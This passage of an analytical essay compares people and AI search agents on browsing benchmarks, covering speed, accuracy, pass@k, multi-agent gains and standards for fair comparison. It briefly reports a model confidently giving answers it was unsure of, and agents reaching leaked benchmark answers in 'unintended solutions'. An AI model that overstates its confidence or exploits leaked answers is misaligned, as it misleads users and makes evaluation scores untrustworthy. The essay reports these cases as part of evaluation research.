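HyperBrowseComp's participants could give up once they had spent an hour on a question. They worked for a mean of 89.5 minutes and a median of 54.6 across all 30 attempts. Half of these times are only lower limits on how long it takes to find the right answer, because participants gave up on four attempts and answered incorrectly on 11.

Aji and colleagues give total running times for the agents over all 423 questions, so one can calculate averages but not medians. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 129.5 hours, or about 18 minutes per question, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19.9 hours, or about 3 minutes per question. On average, people spent about five times as long on a question as Gemini and about 32 times as long as Sol.

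People attempted only ten questions in each of three languages, so their times and the agents' overall times cover different sets of questions. The agents' times for those three languages allow a closer comparison, but they cover every question in each language, including those that people did not attempt.

| Language | People, mean | People, median | Gemini 3.7 Flash, mean | GPT-5.6 Sol, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
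| Indonesian | 40 min | 35 min | 32 min | 2.8 min |
| Thai | 160 min | 60 min | 16 min | 2.6 min |
| Vietnamese | 69 min | 58 min | 2 min | 2.6 min |
| All three, weighted equally | 89.5 min | 54.6 min | 17 min | 2.7 min |

The choice of languages barely changes the agents' overall averages, but the gap between people and Gemini varies widely from language to language. In Indonesian, Gemini was hardly faster than people, who got twice as many of the shared questions right. In Vietnamese, Gemini took about two minutes while people took more than an hour, and Gemini got one more of the ten questions right.

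The Thai mean of 160 minutes looks odd next to the median of 60. With those figures, the five longest Thai attempts must have averaged more than four hours each. Either people kept searching for hours after they were free to stop, or the clock ran while they were doing something else. Without the Thai questions, the overall human mean drops from 89.5 minutes to 54.

The time a task takes can also depend greatly on who does it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, programmers who maintained the code took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while an outside programmer took more than an hour and a half. A Thai student who already knows which archive or video channel a question is about could have a similar advantage.

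The agents' times weren't measured the same way as the people's either. They include the time a model spends grading the answer, so they slightly overstate how long the agents searched. The agents also had to give their best answer after 25 research steps, so some of the shorter times may reflect this limit rather than fast searching.

### Speed without accuracy

The next table adds accuracy, and divides the total time by the number of correct answers.

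| Solver | Questions | Time per question | Correct | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 89.5 min | 50% | 179 min |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 423 | 18.4 min | 32% | 58 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 423 | 6.4 min | 26% | 25 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 423 | 2.8 min | 19% | 15 min |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 423 | 1.2 min | 12% | 10 min |

The faster a solver was, the fewer questions it got right. Luna needed the least time per correct answer but failed on 88% of the questions. A solver that answers only the easiest questions and fails quickly on the rest will look efficient by this measure. The measure also leaves out the time people spend checking wrong answers and the harm from acting on them.

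The search tool can affect both a model's speed and its accuracy. When Aji and colleagues replaced the models' built-in search with a service called Exa, Sol's average time rose from 2.8 to 10.7 minutes and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's average time fell from 18.4 to 3.2 minutes and its accuracy fell from 32% to 22%. An average time such as "three minutes per question" therefore applies to a model with a particular search tool, and means little without the accuracy the model achieved in that time.

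### The share solved by each minute

A better way to report time is the share of all questions each solver has answered correctly by each minute, counting failures as unsolved. We can compare the ten people from the earlier example, with the two-hour limit, to an imaginary agent that attempts the same ten questions, solves five within 20 minutes, and then makes no further progress.

| Solved within | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min | 60 min | 80 min | 120 min |
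|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Agent | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent is ahead for the first hour, the two are level at 80 minutes, and people are ahead at two hours. A study's conclusion about which is better would therefore depend on whether its time limit was one hour or two. A pair of average times, such as Mind2Web 2's 18 minutes for people and 8 for OpenAI Deep Research, can't show whether people overtake the agent. MERRIN's scores at five minutes and without a cut-off provide two points on each curve, more than most of the other studies.

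Curves like these do cross in other kinds of work. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared coding agents with people in a programming contest in which contestants keep improving a program. The agents stopped improving much within a day, while the ten strongest contestants kept improving for days and overtook both agents tested. Those ten probably finished near the top, so the group leaves out contestants who made no progress after the first day. Contestants also get a score for each version, which shows whether a change helped, whereas someone looking for the Korean song has no such guide. It is therefore unclear whether people would overtake agents on BrowseComp after several days.

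Two agents' curves can cross as well. *OWE-Bench* (2026) ran models on engineering tasks with time limits from 1/128 of the full time upwards. OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth. Each doubling of the time added about five points for OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's models, the gain grew from about two points at the shortest limits to about ten at the longest. If Fable follows the pattern of Anthropic's models, it would overtake Astra before the full limit.

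Extending a curve beyond the last recorded minute is risky. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies survival curves, which medical researchers use to show the share of patients still alive, to AI agents' success on tasks of increasing length. A constant risk of failure gives an exponential curve, but a mixture of people with different risks gives a curve that falls more slowly later on. The same mathematics applies to the share of questions still unsolved.

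Suppose people solve half of the remaining easy questions every 10 minutes and half of the remaining hard ones every 160 minutes. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each, people will solve 27% of it in the first 10 minutes and 61% within an hour. Assuming that they keep solving 27% of the remaining questions every 10 minutes would predict 85% within an hour. That prediction is too high because fewer easy questions remain as time passes, and after an hour nearly all the unsolved questions are hard.

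The early part of a curve measured with a long time limit is also not quite the same as a test with a short limit. *OWE-Bench* gave Claude Opus 5.5 different stated time budgets for the same tasks and tools, and treats the stated limit as part of the test conditions rather than just a cap. People may likewise search more patiently at first when they have a longer limit. A fair comparison of two curves therefore needs the same stated limit for both solvers, even if one of them nearly always finishes early.

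## Fair comparison when agents search in parallel

A plot of questions solved over time doesn't show how many people or agents were searching. A person and a team of ten agents may both answer after six minutes, but the agents have done up to an hour of work in total. Most of the human baselines described so far come from people working alone, while some of the highest agent scores on BrowseComp come from several agents working together. How fair that comparison is depends on how the agents share the work and what a reader wants to learn from the scores.

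### Independent attempts and divided work

In the simpler kind of parallel search, several agents attempt the same question independently, and a rule picks one of their answers. In the other kind, the agents divide the work, usually with a lead agent that splits the question into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent, and builds one answer from what the sub-agents find.

Suppose 300 albums might contain the Korean song, and ten searchers each have time to check 24 of them. If they split the list, they cover 240 albums and have an 80% chance of finding the song. If each picks albums at random without consulting the others, some albums are checked more than once, and the chance that at least one searcher finds the song falls to about 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰). With 1,000 albums, the chances are nearly equal, at 24% and 22%, because ten people who each check a small part of a long list rarely overlap.

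Dividing the work helps less when each step depends on the one before. In K-BrowseComp's question about the poem, the search for the poet's tenth collection can't start until the poet is identified, so nine of ten sub-agents would have little to do at first. Independent attempts can still help, because one solver may correctly read the exam question that another misreads.

Splitting a question among agents also creates new ways to fail. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Claude's Research feature. Early versions of the lead agent gave sub-agents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some early versions started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. The lead agent also waited for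 each batch of sub-agents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the rest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers two newer arrangements. In the first, five or ten equal agents all see the full question and message one another, and one submits the answer. In the second, a lead agent can start any number of sub-agents and keep searching while they work. The sub-agents see only the lead's instructions, so if those leave out the seven repetitions of 괜찮아, a sub-agent can't use that clue to rule out a song.

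### Choosing among several answers

When agents have worked independently, the simplest rule is to take their most common answer. Voting works well if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finding the song on each of five attempts. If its wrong answers are always different songs, two correct attempts are enough to win the vote, and voting picks the right song about 71% of the time (with ties broken at random). If every wrong attempt ends at the same wrong song, the right one needs three votes out of five, and voting succeeds only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

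Agents make the second kind of mistake. GPT-5.5 answered Winner instead of Ladies' Code because it didn't check the group against one of the clues, and other attempts by the same model could easily make the same error. This may be partly why, on GAIA, a consensus of 64 attempts raised OpenAI Deep Research's score by only about five percentage points.

The other common rule is to have each agent state how confident it is and to take the most confident answer. Unlike voting, this can select a right answer that only one attempt found. It requires right answers to tend to get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question, but the stated percentages don't have to be accurate. One overconfident wrong answer is enough to make the rule choose wrongly, and more attempts make one more likely. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently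 although it was unsure. A compromise is to weight each vote by its stated confidence.

People who are allowed to give up provide a rough signal of this kind. BrowseComp's trainers submitted an answer in only 29% of attempts, but 86% of those answers were right. If several trainers tried the same question, ignoring the blanks would usually leave a good candidate. An agent that must always answer provides no such signal unless asked for its confidence.

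### Why pass@k promises too much

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is right, so it shows what a perfect choice among the answers would achieve. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.25 and four attempts, the chance that at least one answer is right is 68%. A user would get the right answer that often only by always recognising it. Suppose the user checks the answers one by one and stops at the first that seems to fit. If they always accept a right answer but also accept one wrong answer in ten, they get the right answer 61% of the time. If they accept half of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 39%. Picking one of the four at random gives 25%.

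A user can therefore get closer to pass@k when the answer is easier to check. Checking a table of 2,000 cells is nearly as much work as compiling it, so a user who receives four different tables gains much less than pass@4 implies.

The formula also assumes that all questions are equally hard. If a solver has a 50% chance on half the questions and no chance on the other half, its average is still 25%, but four attempts solve only 47% of the set (half of 1 − 0.5⁴). Extra attempts don't help on questions the solver can't answer or would have got right anyway. Whenever questions differ in difficulty, applying the formula to an average score overestimates how many questions repeated attempts will solve.

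*Mind2Web 2*, the benchmark of tasks such as putting together a furniture list, collected three attempts at each task from people and from agents. The table compares the formula's result with the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Solver | One attempt | Three attempts, formula | Three attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (30 tasks) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (120 tasks) | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
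| Grok DeeperSearch (120 tasks) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Grok DeepSearch (120 tasks) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI Operator (120 tasks) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

All ten agents in the study succeeded at least once on fewer tasks than the formula predicted. OpenAI Deep Research did so on about 48 tasks instead of the predicted 75, a gap far too large to be chance. Its three attempts mostly succeeded or failed on the same tasks. The gap for people was two tasks, which could easily be chance.

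Three attempts raised the human score by 29 points and Deep Research's by 12, but this comparison favours people because the human attempts came from three different people, while the agent's all came from the same system. Suppose half of all people know a useful website and have a 90% chance of solving a task, and the other half have a 10% chance. A randomly chosen person who tries twice will succeed at least once about 59% of the time, since someone who doesn't know the website on the first try probably won't on the second. If two different people try once each, at least one will succeed 75% of the time. The people and the agent were also tested on different task sets.

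A closer match for three different people would be several different models. HyperBrowseComp provides something like this, since Aji and colleagues ran five models with their built-in search on all 423 questions. If the five had failed independently, together they would have solved about 69% of the questions. They actually solved 179, or 42%, compared with 32% for the best model alone. The models came from only two companies, OpenAI and Google, which may partly explain why they tended to fail on the same questions. But 49 questions were solved by only one model, so running several models did help.

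The formula becomes less accurate as the number of attempts grows. Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp. If its attempts were independent and the questions equally hard, 64 attempts would almost certainly solve every question, but it failed 14% of them every time. The gap is even clearer on WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites such as online shops rather than on the open web. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0% with one attempt and 74.0% with five, while the formula predicts 99.7% with five. More attempts help little with the quarter of tasks that the model keeps failing.

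### Measured gains from dividing the work

The largest published gain comes from Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent system. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. The figure appears to be relative (a rise from 40 to 76 points, for example), but Anthropic doesn't give the scores. The advantage was clearest on questions that split naturally into parts. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

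Much of that gain probably came simply from doing more work. In Anthropic's data, an agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as one agent. A separate analysis of BrowseComp attributed 80% of the variation in performance to token use alone. Anthropic also concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. However, a single agent may not use the same number of tokens as effectively, because its context window fills up, while each sub-agent starts with an empty one.

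Gains on BrowseComp itself are much smaller. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct what the company calls an agent swarm, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports the results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's system cards, and those for Claude Opus 4.8 come from Steel.dev's list. The table also repeats two pairs of scores given earlier. The last column gives the gain as a share of the single agent's failures.

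| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 | 33% |

(Claude Opus 5's 90.5% differs slightly from the 90.8% given earlier because Anthropic ran this comparison on a pre-release configuration.)

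All six gains are below 5.5 points. They look small partly because a system that already solves 90% of the questions can gain at most 10 points. Removing a third of its remaining failures would be a substantial improvement but would add only about three points. All the figures come from developers, who had a strong incentive to tune the multi-agent version carefully.

A swarm's measured gain depends heavily on which single agent it is compared with. Working alone, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% when it had to stop once its memory was full, and 74.9% when it could discard old material and continue. The swarm scored almost 18 points above the first result, but a single agent can gain about 14 of those points by managing its memory, so the swarm adds only 3.5.

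Gains varied on tasks that require long lists. On WideSearch, the benchmark of very large tables, the swarm raised Kimi K2.5's score for individual items from 72.7% to 79.0%. On DeepSearchQA, whose 900 questions also ask for complete lists, Anthropic reports a smaller rise for Claude Opus 4.6, from 91.3 to 92.5. Each figure came from a single run, so part of that difference may be noise.

The gains in speed are more impressive than those in accuracy. On BrowseComp, five Claude Opus 5 agents were 5.6 times as fast as one, but ten were only 5.9 times as fast. The small further gain is presumably because some steps have to wait for others and agents spend time reading one another's messages. Kimi's announcement of its model reports a similar speed-up, with 80% less running time in internal tests. In wide searches, Kimi's swarm of agents also needed between a third and about a fifth as many critical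 steps (roughly, steps that must follow one another) as one agent.

The token limits probably explain why five agents were more than five times faster than one, since dividing the work could make them at most five times faster. The single agent could use ten million tokens on a question, while each team member had to stop at one million, so the longest searches ended sooner. Anthropic also calculated these times instead of measuring them. For each agent, it divided the tokens by fixed processing speeds and added the time its tools took, then used the slowest agent's time for the team. This method makes different set-ups comparable but doesn't show how long a user would have waited.

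Under those limits, the ten-agent team and the single agent could each use at most ten million tokens in total, but the team still cost more. One reason may be that a single agent finishes an easy question early, while a team starts ten searches on every question. Anthropic says a team can reach a given score sooner, but for more money. OpenAI offers a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting, which runs four agents by default and ran up to sixteen on BrowseComp.

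More searching also gives agents more chances to come across a leaked answer. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp runs for unintended solutions, it flagged 11 in the multi-agent runs and three in the single-agent runs. Eleven out of 1,266 questions is less than one percentage point, too little to account for the multi-agent gain, but the bias grows with the number of agents.

### When several agents did worse

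OWL, a multi-agent system, scored 17.7% on HyperBrowseComp with Gemini 3.7 Flash, while the same model scored 31.7% using its built-in search. OWL gives its agents different roles, such as coordinating, researching and combining results. It made about 27 searches and other tool calls per question and used roughly fourteen times as many recorded tokens as the built-in search. The total running time was about the same, at 125 and 130 hours.

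More than a fifth of OWL's runs (93 of 423) ended in a technical failure. In 51 of these, an agent took too long over one step, and in 28 the system used up its limit of 250 calls to the model. OWL scored 22.7% on the runs that finished, which may slightly overstate its performance because runs on hard questions were probably more likely to fail.

The search tools differed as well as the number of agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several agents. OWL relied mostly on the search engine DuckDuckGo, while the built-in version had Google's own search. When Aji and colleagues gave a single agent running the same model the search service Exa, it scored 22.2%, almost the same as OWL's completed runs. Losing Google's search may therefore explain most of the drop that technical failures don't explain. The result still shows that adding agents doesn't reliably make up for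 poorer search or unstable software. Anyone comparing people with a multi-agent system needs to know which system was used.

### Five standards of fairness

Suppose a study gives 100 hard questions to three kinds of solver. For each question, ten sub-agents work for 6 minutes, one person works for an hour, and ten people work for 6 minutes. Each team or individual submits one final answer per question. The numbers are invented but plausible.

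| Arrangement | Elapsed time | Total effort | Cost per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sub-agents | 6 min | 60 agent-minutes | $3 | 35 |
| One person | 60 min | 60 person-minutes | $25 | 40 |
| Ten people | 6 min | 60 person-minutes | $25 | 20 |

Suppose also that a person working alone has solved six questions by minute 6. Suppose that for 25 questions, at least one of the ten people finds the right answer, but the group submits it for only 20. The next table applies five standards to these results.

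| Standard | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal elapsed time | What can I have in 6 minutes? | Agents 35, ten people 20, one person 6 |
| Equal total effort | Who gets more out of an hour of searching? | One person 40, agents 35, ten people 20 |
| Equal cost | What does $3 buy? | Agents 35, one person for about 7 minutes perhaps 7 |
| Equal number of attempts | How often is the answer I receive right? | One person 40, agents 35, ten people 20 |
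| Best available team | What is the most each side can do? | Unknown without further tests |

The agents win under two standards and the single person under two others, on the same data.

**Equal elapsed time** suits someone with a deadline, who doesn't care how many agents are running. Its main weakness is that it ignores the number of agents, so a developer could run a thousand for the same 6 minutes and the comparison would still count as equal. A human team can also add people, but it can't put them to work as quickly. If ten people each need a minute to read the question and another to agree who does what, only 40 of their 60 person-minutes are left for searching. If the limit is no longer than VeriWeb's, the result also depends heavily on reading speed.

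Equal total effort removes the advantage of having more searchers, and all three arrangements in the example meet this standard. It suits a researcher who wants to know how well each side uses its working time. Even so, one person who works for an hour solves twice as many questions as ten people who work for 6 minutes each, because a long chain of clues doesn't divide into ten short searches.

This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how many minutes of a person's work equal one minute of an agent's. An agent may not do more in a minute than a person, since it also spends time generating text and waiting for tools. On Mind2Web 2, people visited about six pages a minute, while OWL made about one and a half tool calls a minute on HyperBrowseComp. The tasks differ and a tool call isn't the same as a page visit, so these rates don't show that people work faster, but they do show how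 arbitrary any conversion between agent time and human time is. Counting tokens would be more precise for comparing agents with one another, but there is no equivalent measure for people.

A manager deciding whether to pay for a research assistant or an agent would want to compare them at **equal cost**. In the example, $3 buys one run of the agent team or about seven minutes of a person's time at $25 an hour. The $25 that pays for an hour of the person's time would buy eight runs of the team, and a user who can recognise the right answer among eight would score above 35. If a single agent reaches the same score for less money, as Anthropic's results suggest, the fair comparison is with the single agent rather than the team.

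However, a comparison based on prices soon goes out of date and reveals little about skill. At the $100 an hour that VeriWeb paid for its timed test, $3 buys less than two minutes of searching. A developer could halve its prices without improving its agent. The published costs are also idealised. Anthropic's estimates for its teams assume that every passage a model rereads is billed at the lower rate for stored text. These figures also exclude the time the user spends checking the answer, which could easily be the largest expense for a difficult table.

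The **equal number of attempts** standard, used by K-BrowseComp, allows each side one final answer and compares how often it is right. Under this standard, the ten people can't be credited with 25 correct answers when they submitted only 20, and a developer can't compare an agent's pass@10 with a person's pass@1.

But attempts can involve very different amounts of work. If ten agents work separately and a vote picks one answer, that counts as one attempt. A person's attempt can last half an hour or two hours. Users can therefore judge from this standard how far to trust the answer, but they can't judge who searches better unless the study also reports how much work went into each attempt.

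The last standard drops matching and lets each side use the **best available team**. It suits claims about what people or agents are capable of, where limiting either side makes no sense. The best team need not be any of the three arrangements in the example. The human side might choose ten people working for a whole day, led by a reference librarian, and the agents might run for an hour instead of 6 minutes.

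Nobody can show that a team is the best available, so the side with more money and more practice has an advantage. Developers come close to fielding the best available team for their own systems, with ten agents and software they have tuned over several releases. No study described here has done anything comparable for people on BrowseComp, where the human figure of 25% comes from single trainers with no recorded chance to consult anyone. The upper limit of about 94% calculated earlier for ten trainers per question is close to the 93.6% scored by Claude Opus 5's ten-agent team. A real group of ten would score lower, partly because someone would still have to pick the right answer, but it could score well above 25%.

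The best human team in 2026 would probably use AI agents, and its score would then no longer be a human baseline. Testing this mixed team may still be the most useful comparison for someone who needs a question answered.
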